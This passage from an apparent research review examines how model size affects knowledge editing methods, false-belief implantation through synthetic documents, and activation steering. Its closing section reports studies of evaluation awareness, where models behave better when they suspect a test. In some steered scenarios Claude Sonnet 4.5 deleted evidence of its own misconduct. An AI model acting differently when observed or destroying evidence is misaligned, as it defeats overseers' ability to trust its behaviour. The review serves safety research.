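$$\hat W k_* = v_*, \qquad \hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The left equation gives the condition the edit must meet, and the right one shows how to meet it. $C$ describes how the model's keys vary. Hu and colleagues also use it, and ROME computes it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added part is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of a single row, which makes it a *rank-one* update.

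Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, $W$ returns every key unchanged, and the model's keys use the second number more than the first. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and the search finds that the value (3.5, 1) produces "Paris". Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.25\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

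The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3.5, 1), as the condition requires. A subject with the key (0, 1) used to get the value (0, 1) and now gets (0.5, 1), so a fifth of the edit spills over to it. Hu and colleagues calculated this same overlap between pairs of facts. A subject with the key (1, −4) has no overlap with the Space Needle, so its value stays the same. Without the correction for $C$, half of the edit would spill over to the key (0, 1).

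A matrix that meets the condition exists for any nonzero key, however large the model is. Size can matter only by affecting whether some value makes the later layers answer "Paris", whether a reworded question produces nearly the same key, and how much the keys of other subjects overlap. The search for $v_*$ runs the whole model, so it accounts for whatever the later layers add, including any duplicates of the old fact. CAA computes its vector from average activations without this adjustment, which may be one reason edits can override known facts and the caracara vector could not.

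### Editors that broke down in large models

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a small separate network to produce edits. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which shows how to move each weight to make the new answer more likely. With only one example, fine-tuning tends to overfit, so the model learns the answer to that exact question and may change its answers to others. Their method, MEND, uses the trained network to adjust the gradient before applying it to the weights.

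For one example, the gradient of a weight matrix is itself a column multiplied by a row, $\delta u^{\top}$. Here $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. The editor network $g$ reads both vectors and returns altered versions, which give the edit:

$$(\tilde u, \tilde\delta) = g(u,\delta), \qquad \tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

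During training, the researchers make an edit, check whether a reworded question gets the new answer and an unrelated question keeps its old one, and adjust $g$ to do better on both. The two vectors make this practical in a large model. The gradient of a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has 100 million numbers, but $u$ and $\delta$ together have 20,000. Even a simple linear network mapping the full gradient to a rank-one edit would need about 2 trillion parameters.

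Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with fine-tuning and two earlier trained editors. Editable Neural Networks (ENN) trains the model in advance so that later fine-tuning makes good edits. KnowledgeEditor (KE), from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), trains a separate network that edits by masking parts of the gradient. The table gives the edit success rate in percent, measured here on both the original question and its rewordings.

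| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | ENN | KE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing text | distilGPT-2, 82 million | 29 | 93 | 25 | 86 |
| Continuing text | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 55 | out of memory | 0 | 81 |
| Continuing text | GPT-J, 6 billion | 80 | out of memory | 1 | 88 |
| Answering questions | BART-base, 139 million | 96 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Answering questions | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | 58 | out of memory | 3 | 88 |
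| Answering questions | T5-XXL, 11 billion | 87 | out of memory | 4 | 89 |

The researchers could not fit ENN's training on their hardware for the larger models, because it keeps a second copy of the original model in memory and computes gradients of gradients. ENN had been the best editor on text continuation in the smallest model.

KE ran on the large models, but almost none of its edits worked. The cause is less clear, and size alone is a poor explanation. KE had only 25% success on text continuation in a model with 82 million parameters. Meng and colleagues then trained it for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. In a question-answering test, 92.4% of its edits succeeded after training on questions of the same kind, and 65.5% after training on text continuation. Either KE's success rate falls sharply somewhere between 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, or it depends heavily on the model and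 the training setup.

The two T5 models offer the best size comparison here because they belong to one family. Fine-tuning's score rose from 58% to 87% as size increased about fourfold, while MEND's stayed at about 88%. GPT-Neo and GPT-J show the same pattern more weakly. Larger models may have been easier to edit with a crude method like fine-tuning, perhaps because they connect a question with its rewordings more readily. MEND's steady results did not come from tuning it for particular models, since it used the same settings at every size.

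### From 1.5 to 20 billion parameters

The ROME paper compares two model sizes on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, using 7,500 of them for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, an easier standard than Mitchell and colleagues used.

| Editor | Edit success, 1.5B | Edit success, 6B | Generalization, 1.5B | Generalization, 6B | Locality, 1.5B | Locality, 6B |
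|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 18.6 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 96.6 | 40.4 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 99.6 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 97.4 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 37.9 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 99.1 | 75.4 | 78.9 |

Edit success is at least 97% in every case, so model size can change it very little. How size affects the other two scores, for rewordings and for neighbouring facts (locality), depends on the editor. In the larger model, GPT-J, fine-tuning carries over to more rewordings but ruins far more neighbouring facts, and MEND does the reverse. ROME scores slightly higher on both in GPT-J, although it also lowers locality by more there (4.1 points against 2.7).

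Before editing, GPT-J gave the true answer a probability 7.2 points higher than the false one on average, compared with 4.8 points for GPT-2 XL. After a ROME edit, the false answer led by 99.4 points in GPT-J and 97.9 in GPT-2 XL. On reworded prompts, it led by 74.1 points in GPT-J and 62.7 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's stronger initial preference for the true answer therefore did not make it harder to edit.

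Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested this more directly. They measured how surprising each new fact was to a model before the edit and how unlikely the model still found it afterwards:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s, r), \qquad \text{failure} = -\log P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s, r)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation (such as "is located in") and $o^*$ the new answer. The table shows the correlation between surprise and failure over 2,000 facts. MEMIT extends ROME to insert many facts at once.

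| Editor | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| ROME | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| MEMIT | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that the more a fact contradicts what a model has learned, the harder it is to insert. This holds for the two GPT-2 models, but in GPT-J, how surprising the new fact is to the model explains less than 1% of the variation in how well ROME and MEMIT work. The correlation also disappeared in GPT-J for both methods on a second set of 198 facts, which included "A cat is a kind of plant". This is likely because nearly all of these edits succeed in GPT-J, leaving little variation to explain. In all of their early tests, the probability a model gave the true answer before the edit had no significant link with difficulty. So knowing a fact well does not seem to make it harder to overwrite, at least in models of up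 to 6 billion parameters.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, took the comparison up to 20 billion parameters with MEMIT. ROME meets its condition exactly for one fact, but each later edit disturbs the earlier ones, and in GPT-J its scores began to fall at around 32 edits. MEMIT solves for all the new facts together and accepts a small error on each:

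$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ holds the gaps between the new values and the current ones, and $C_0$ stands for the keys already stored. In the two-number example above, with the same matrix as $C_0$, this formula would close only 56% of the gap. MEMIT therefore spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It changes one layer, runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, and gives the next layer its share of it.

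The researchers inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J and into GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

| Measure (%) | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | GPT-NeoX before | GPT-NeoX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 15.2 | 98.9 | 16.8 | 97.2 |
| Generalization | 17.7 | 88.6 | 18.3 | 82.2 |
| Locality | 83.5 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 70.8 |

GPT-NeoX, the larger model, does slightly worse on all three measures. The smaller overlaps that Hu and colleagues found suggest that bigger lookup tables have more room for new facts, in which case GPT-NeoX should have done better. The gap in generalization is about 6 points and the margins of error are under 2, so chance in the choice of facts does not explain it. But the two models were trained separately, and the test measures how much thousands of edited facts interfere with each other more than how hard any single fact is to change. ROME and MEND,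 which struggle with many edits, did far worse. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers, and MEND left the model almost unchanged.

### Stating the new fact in the prompt

*In-context editing* leaves the weights unchanged. A retriever picks examples and adds them to the prompt with the new fact. The examples are usually questions that show when the fact should change the answer and when it should not. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates this method by the same three measures as a weight edit, but its generalization measure also covers answers that follow logically from the new fact.

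Editing a fact through the prompt should suit larger models, which are generally better at following examples. In an early comparison, *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) found that GPT-3 left neighbouring facts unchanged much more often than the smaller TK-Instruct model when both received the same prompt. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) gives figures for six newer models. The last column shows how well they kept existing knowledge.

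| Model | Edit success (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 57 | 42 | 39 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 46 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86 | 71 | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 89 | 77 | 70 |
| Mistral v0.2, 7 billion | 53 | 42 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 89 | 81 | 66 |

Within Qwen 2.5, all three scores rise by more than 30 points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Llama models differ by only 3 points in edit success, but by 10 on reworded questions. Mistral scores lower than a Llama model less than half its size. The paper attributes this to Mistral's short context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. So in-context editing seems to improve with size among small models, but the largest model compared has only 8 billion parameters.

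*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) used in-context editing on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but left GPT-2 and GPT-J out of that comparison. Its test counts an edit only if the model answered related questions correctly before the edit and gave the new fact after it. At most 20% of the edits met both conditions in the two smaller models. To compare model sizes on such a test, a researcher must either use different facts for each model or keep only the facts that the smallest model gets right, which are probably the easiest.

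A larger chat model may also refuse the new fact. In *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that an in-context editor scored much lower on Llama 2 70B Chat than on ChatGPT. The Llama model often declined to answer when the new fact contradicted its existing knowledge. Part of their scoring probably understates the problem, because a refusal that mentions neither answer still gets half a point for leaving out the old one. The study has no smaller Llama 2 model for comparison, and training that encourages a model to correct false claims could produce the same behaviour at any size.

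*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that stating the edited facts in the prompt worked better than MEMIT on two benchmarks when there were few facts, but did poorly with large batches.

### The size of a separate editing model

Song and colleagues propose postEdit, which stores new facts in a separate memory and leaves the main model's weights and prompt unchanged. The main model answers the user's question as usual. A retriever then finds the closest stored fact, and a smaller model, the post-editor, either rewrites the answer to fit that fact or leaves it alone. The edit therefore doesn't depend on the main model adopting the new fact.

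The researchers varied the size of the post-editor from 460 million to 13 billion parameters. Editing scores rose substantially up to 1.8 billion and slowly after that. On CounterFact, the 1.8-billion-parameter post-editor, fine-tuned for the task, outperformed GPT-4 working from instructions alone. These figures show how large a model must be to edit another model's text, but they don't measure whether large models accept edits.

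### Above 8 billion parameters

Recent papers on weight editing rarely test models with more than 8 billion parameters. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested models with 2.7, 6 and 8 billion parameters, each from a different family. Their method adds one artificial neuron to a model and uses a second network to generate that neuron's weights for each question. They argue that the number of facts the method can store does not depend on the size of the edited model, but their three models are too similar in size to test this.

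*ALOE* (2026) tests Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with streams of up to 1,301 edits, and shows how much models of nearly the same size can differ. AlphaEdit, a leading editor, was competitive in Llama 2, but in Llama 3.1 its locality fell to between 33% and 58%. On CounterFact, edit success for ROME, MEMIT and MEND fell to almost nothing in both Llama models. MEMIT had handled 10,000 facts in GPT-J in a single batch, so its failure here is probably due more to adding edits one after another than to model size. ALOE's own edits succeeded at least 95.5% of the time in every test, but worked on only 22% to 47% of reworded questions.

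The main exception is *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), which applies a form of fine-tuning limited to a chosen layer to Qwen 2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports reliable updates and intact general abilities at the larger sizes. The choice of layer mattered, as it does in steering. Searching every layer of the 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so the researchers started from the best layer of the 7-billion one. Keeping the default position worked well at 14 billion parameters, but at 32 billion a position in proportion to the model's depth worked better. An editing method that seems to perform worse in a larger model may therefore only be applied to the wrong layer.

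The same paper attributes the 7-billion-parameter limit to the computing resources that editing requires. ROME and similar editors need the matrix $C$, which has a row and a column for every number in a key, so doubling the length of the keys quadruples the size of the matrix. The paper calls scaling these methods practically infeasible, which seems too strong, because Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran MEMIT on a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 with two workstation graphics cards.

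No study in this literature has tested the same editor on the same facts, one edit at a time, across several sizes of one model family, with the best layer found separately for each size. The largest models tested have 72 billion parameters for weight edits and 175 billion for facts given in the prompt, and neither result covers the frontier models of 2026.

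## What editing damages, and how deep the edit goes

An edit can succeed on the fact it targets and still harm the rest of the model, which researchers call collateral damage. Locality scores detect some of this damage by checking answers about other subjects, but they would not detect that a model had lost the ability to do arithmetic. An edit can also be shallow, meaning that the model gives the new answer to the expected question but does not use the new fact elsewhere. Model size could affect the damage and the depth separately.

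### Ten edits to six sizes of Pythia

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited six Pythia models with ROME and MEMIT. They inserted false facts one after another, without undoing the earlier ones, and then tested each model's general abilities on MMLU, grade-school maths problems, a set of hard reasoning tasks and a test of common sense. They concluded that ROME's damage grew more slowly in larger models, while the damage from MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did not depend on size. The paper's headline finding is that larger models show fewer side effects after editing, but its analysis supports this only for ROME.

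The MMLU scores (in percent) don't fully support it for that one either.

| Pythia model | Unedited | ROME, 10 edits | ROME, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 24.4 | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 410 million | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 26.3 |
| 1 billion | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 25.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 12 billion | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 25.9 |

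After ten edits with ROME, the two middle-sized models keep most of their MMLU score, but the two smallest fail and the two largest do almost as badly. By 50 edits, every model scores at or near zero. Even the middle models were damaged more than MMLU suggests, since the 1-billion-parameter model's score on the reasoning tasks fell from 25.4% to 0.5% after ten edits.

A bigger problem is that none of the unedited Pythia models scores much above 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing gets on its four-option questions. A model could therefore lose everything it knows without its score changing. The steady MEMIT scores show that the models still named an option after 100 edits, and the zeros under ROME show that they no longer did, but neither result is much evidence of what the models knew. All twelve MEMIT scores for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are also identical, which is probably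 a copying mistake. The table has no PMET scores for Pythia.

The settings may matter too. In GPT-J, which is about as large as Pythia 6.9B, ROME's scores began to fall only at around 32 edits. Li and colleagues took their settings from a public toolkit and acknowledge that these can change the results significantly.

Their tests of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are more informative, because both models score well above chance. Llama 2's MMLU score fell only from 45.9% to 45.7% after 1,000 edits with PMET. Mistral has about the same number of parameters, but its score fell from 62.3% to zero within 20 edits. Here too, model family can matter more than size.

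Editing can also damage a model's answers before it stops producing meaningful text. Asked a maths problem whose answer is 366, Llama 2 7B still answered correctly after ten ROME edits. After 50 it wrote a readable solution but gave the answer as 9, and after 100 its output had collapsed. Li and colleagues call the final stage, in which a model returns empty strings or random characters, the muting effect. It appeared after 10,000 sequential edits with all three methods they tested that far.

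### Two meanings of "more resistant"

If later work with better tests found that larger models lose less ability when edited, the edits could be doing less collateral damage, or they could be weaker, since a model that hardly changes is unlikely to lose much. Li and colleagues measured general abilities and deliberately left out edit success, generalization and locality, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

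MEND was among the least damaging methods tested, and Llama 2 7B scored 45.7% on MMLU after 1,000 MEND edits. But MEND edits made in large numbers barely took hold in GPT-J or in two of the models that *ALOE* tested, so MEND may preserve abilities mainly because few of its edits last.

A fairer measure divides the loss by the number of edits that worked:

$$\text{cost per working edit} = \frac{A_0 - A_n}{n\,s_n}$$

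Here $A_0$ and $A_n$ are the scores on a general test before and after $n$ edits, and $s_n$ is the share of the $n$ new facts that the model still gives at the end. With invented numbers for 50 edits:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the general test | 10 points | 4 points |
| New facts that last | 90% | 20% |
| Cost per working edit | 0.22 points | 0.40 points |

The larger model looks more than twice as resistant on the first row, yet each working edit costs it almost twice as much.

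Hu and colleagues found that stored facts overlap less in larger models. This should make each edit spill over less, which is some reason to expect a real reduction in damage. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* is better evidence than the Pythia scores because it checked both the edits and the models' general abilities, but its fine-tuning results may not carry over to ROME or MEMIT.

### When a model gives the new answer and denies it

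The usual test of edit success may reward shallow edits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applied nine editing methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They inserted 2,000 facts in batches of 100 and asked about the same facts in other ways.

One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The researchers then asked it whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. A model that had learned the new fact should answer "true".

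The table gives the results for MEMIT on four datasets of edits, in percent.

| Dataset | Qwen, gives the new answer | Qwen, calls it true | Llama, gives the new answer | Llama, calls it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 95.4 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 96.7 | 32.8 |

Every score falls, and most fall a long way. But the true-or-false test has its own flaw, because it contains only statements that the edits should have made true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score 100%. This may explain why Qwen, edited with a method called EMMET, gave the new MQuAKE answer 38.2% of the time but got 74.1% on the true-or-false test. The scoring can also lower results, because it drops statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those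 that it called true before and false after, which count as failures.

The researchers also added the word "not" to the prompts. After the MEMIT edits, Llama completed "is not" with the new answer for 69.4% of the Multi-CounterFact facts. For example, it would complete "Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "English". This is likely because these editors attach the new value to the subject's last word, so the model retrieves "English" at "Darrieux", before it reaches "not", and only later processing can reverse the answer.

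Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that editors create a shortcut from a name to a word, and that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on negated questions in all four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama gave the new answer after "is" for 77.5% of facts and after "is not" for 6.2%, so it mostly handled the negation there. Language models can also mishandle "not" without any editing, and the tables don't show how often the two unedited models did so with facts they already knew.

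The study doesn't test the effect of size, since its two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama beat Qwen on the true-or-false test by 16 to 47 points, depending on the dataset. A larger model might connect the new answer to more of its other knowledge, or it might have more stored knowledge that contradicts that answer. These results don't favour either possibility.

### Teaching a fact with thousands of documents

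A deeper edit probably has to reach more than one association. *Synthetic document finetuning* attempts this by training a model on documents that treat the false fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this in four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. One of their facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F.
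2. Have another model write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, about 20 million tokens in all.
3. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and start each synthetic document with a marker that the model does not have to predict. Both measures make the model less likely to bring up cakes when nobody has asked.
4. Train the model to predict this text, as in its original training.

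They then tested the depth of the belief in three ways. A deep belief should show up in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It should survive scrutiny, such as a debate with a second model that points out contradictions. Its internal representation should also resemble that of the model's existing knowledge. They checked this with probes that separate true statements from false ones.

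Most of these tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Placing the false fact in the prompt worked well on related tasks but much less well under scrutiny. The model trained on documents used the new fact and mostly defended it, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

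AlphaEdit, the local weight edit in the comparison, did badly throughout. Slocum and colleagues inserted whole narratives, which they had to break into short claims for AlphaEdit to process, and using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help. The comparison shows that a local edit transfers a complicated story poorly, which would probably be true at 8 billion parameters as well. In Llama 3 8B, the same method passed Liu and colleagues' true-or-false test for 76.5% of the Multi-CounterFact facts, the best score of the nine methods. But those facts were single sentences, so the difference between the two results is not good evidence of an effect of model size.

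The documents seem to work because they are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but reduced their variety, in the extreme case to rewordings of a single description. The model still answered direct questions with the false fact, but it did much worse on questions where the fact mattered only indirectly. A local edit resembles the extreme case, since it builds one link from one subject.

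Even so, the model may not truly believe the implanted facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a stricter probe to distinguish implanted false facts from true ones, and it caught all but the most plausible false ones, such as invented events dated after the model's training data ends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is about as hard as checking whether any model believes anything.

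### Belief from 1 to 72 billion parameters

Slocum and colleagues also tested the document method by implanting six false facts in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Two facts were blatantly false, two were subtly false and two concerned recent events. Measured belief in the facts was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. On open questions it stayed flat as size increased, because even the small models were near the maximum. It rose with size on two harder tests, in which the model had to choose between the false version and the true one.

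Within one model, plausibility mattered. The probability that the unedited Llama 3.3 70B assigned to the false version explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the documents worked on most tests. Larger models have more prior knowledge about gravity and cakes, which might make them harder to edit. The researchers suggest that larger models also generalize better from the same training text, and that this may outweigh their stronger prior knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues' results for fine-tuning in the two T5 models fit this explanation.

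Three things weaken the result. The researchers developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which showed the strongest belief of all the models, so some of the rise could come from tuning the method to a large model. The comparison also covers only six facts. Finally, the trends come from fairly direct questions about the facts, while the researchers ran the debates and coding tasks that test how deeply a model holds them mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison therefore shows that larger models take in the facts at least as readily as smaller ones, but not whether they hold them more deeply.

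Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken a false belief in Qwen3 32B when Slocum and colleagues tested the objection that more capable models might reason their way out of one. They had the model think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions. One answer cited 350°F as the common advice but still gave 450°F.

They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using invented conversations because OpenAI's service did not accept plain documents. The largest model in the series showed the strongest belief. This result extends the trend with capability, but it can't be plotted against parameter count because OpenAI has not published the models' sizes. All of these models are well behind the frontier of 2026.

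### What the documents damage

Training on documents has side effects that a local edit might avoid. When Slocum and colleagues trained models without the web pages and the marker, the models mentioned the implanted topic in answers to distantly related questions. One model, trained to believe that an ALS drug had won easy approval, brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Using the web pages and the marker greatly reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them.

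Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a less visible cost in Qwen3 8B. They asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups:

$$\text{separation} = \overline{p}_{\text{real things}} - \overline{p}_{\text{fictional things}}$$

A score of 1 means the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means it can't. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of this ability, but their scores on MMLU and two other tests stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. Li and colleagues' general tests would not have detected this damage.

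Sutradhar and Roger propose training a model once on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a statement of its fact, so that it learns to believe whatever fact a later prompt contains. On new facts, the model acted on the statement without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, against 9% for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it gave in more easily when users challenged it. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

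The two approaches to changing a fact scale differently with model size. A local edit is fast, taking about 12 seconds with ROME in Llama 2 7B, but someone has to find the right layer again for each model, and there is no evidence in these studies that the edit goes deeper as the model grows. The document method doesn't require choosing a layer. Writing the documents cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per fact regardless of model size, although training on them takes more compute in a larger model. They found evidence that the method still works in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not measure whether its side effects grow across those sizes.

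## Steering large models that may know they are being tested

Some language models recognize when they are in a safety test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and mention it in their answers. This awareness makes test results hard to trust, because a model that behaves well when it expects to be graded may behave differently with real users. Developers therefore steer the model away from directions associated with being in a test, then check whether it behaves worse.

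*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* dates the first clear sign that a model could recognize a test to March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked that a test looked unrealistic. By February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had deceived less in Apollo's tests partly because it recognized them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a finding by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) that evaluation awareness increases with size in open models. If larger models are also harder to steer, steering would fail in the models most likely to recognize a test.

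### Steering open models toward test awareness

Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". As in CAA, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the pairs. In all six models, this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests at some layer. At the best layer, it ranked a random benchmark question and a random user request in the correct order more than 70% of the time.

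They then steered four of the models, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, while the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark. They scaled the vector to the average length of the residual stream, so the strengths below are relative to that length. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (the steered model changes its answer because it thinks it is in a test). They also checked a few samples separately to find the strength at which outputs became empty, repetitive or garbled.

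| Model | Strongest push in the main sweep | Score without steering | Largest rise in score | First breakdown, up to strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8 | 0.03 | about 1.5 | none seen |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.6 | 0.04 | irregular | 0.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2.4 | 0.07 | about 0.7 | none seen |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.0 | 0.06 | about 0.2 | none seen |

In both families, steering worked better in the smaller model. The Olmo "Think" rows are not a fair comparison, because the researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter model more than twice as strongly. But when they steered earlier training stages of both Olmo models at the same strengths, up to 1, every peak was again lower in the larger model. They searched all the layers of the smaller model but only about the middle third of the larger one, so they may have missed its best layer.

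The steering strengths at which models break down are also uncertain. Heidari and colleagues report many empty answers from Qwen3 32B in the main sweep, but the settings they list for that model stop at 0.6, below the point where they say breakdown begins. The other models didn't break down, but their answers may not have been useful, since a fluent answer can ignore the question.

The paper describes using random directions as a control when reading awareness, but not when steering it. A vector built from the word "evaluator" might just make a model talk about evaluation, as the Paris direction made models talk about Paris. A high score would then show that the vector changed the topic rather than the model's conclusion about its situation.

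Training changed the effect of steering even when model size stayed the same. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, steering raised the score more at each later stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest before any instruction training, then shrank, and partly recovered in the final version.

These experiments mostly test increasing a model's awareness of being tested, whereas developers want to reduce it. All four models rarely mentioned tests without steering, so steering away from awareness had almost nothing to reduce. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same limitation in Nemotron 49B. Suppressing awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, but words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its answers even without steering. Inducing awareness raised that figure to 5.2% and lowered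 the self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so awareness can change how this model behaves.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Frontier models mention tests much more often. Heidari and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have reported evaluation awareness in their own models. Anthropic has published steering experiments in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models.

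Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. Without steering, over 80% of Sonnet 4.5's answers mentioned that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four came from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

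Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The share of misaligned actions rose from 0% to between 0 and 5% for most vectors, and to at most 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random features of the same length reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so the rise did not come from disturbing the model alone. This control is weaker for the four sentence-pair vectors, because their lengths varied.

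In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector for "testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic suggests that the unsteered model may have refused partly because of an unspoken awareness that it was being tested, but also that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

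The effect depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned tests every time, and suppression produced only one or a few misaligned actions. On a third set, about financial crimes, suppression produced none. The effect also depended on training, since the same interventions raised misaligned actions much more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Training does not normally change the number of parameters, so size doesn't explain this large difference in steerability.

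Later system cards repeated the experiment with different vectors and tests:

| Model | Relative strength | Effect of suppression on misaligned behaviour | Effect of control vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25, middle layer | Modest rise in simulated conversations, little elsewhere | Similar but weaker |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1, vectors from all layers | Moderate rise for one of four vectors | Much smaller |
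| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 0.1, vectors from all layers | Moderate rise for all three vectors | More modest or not significant |

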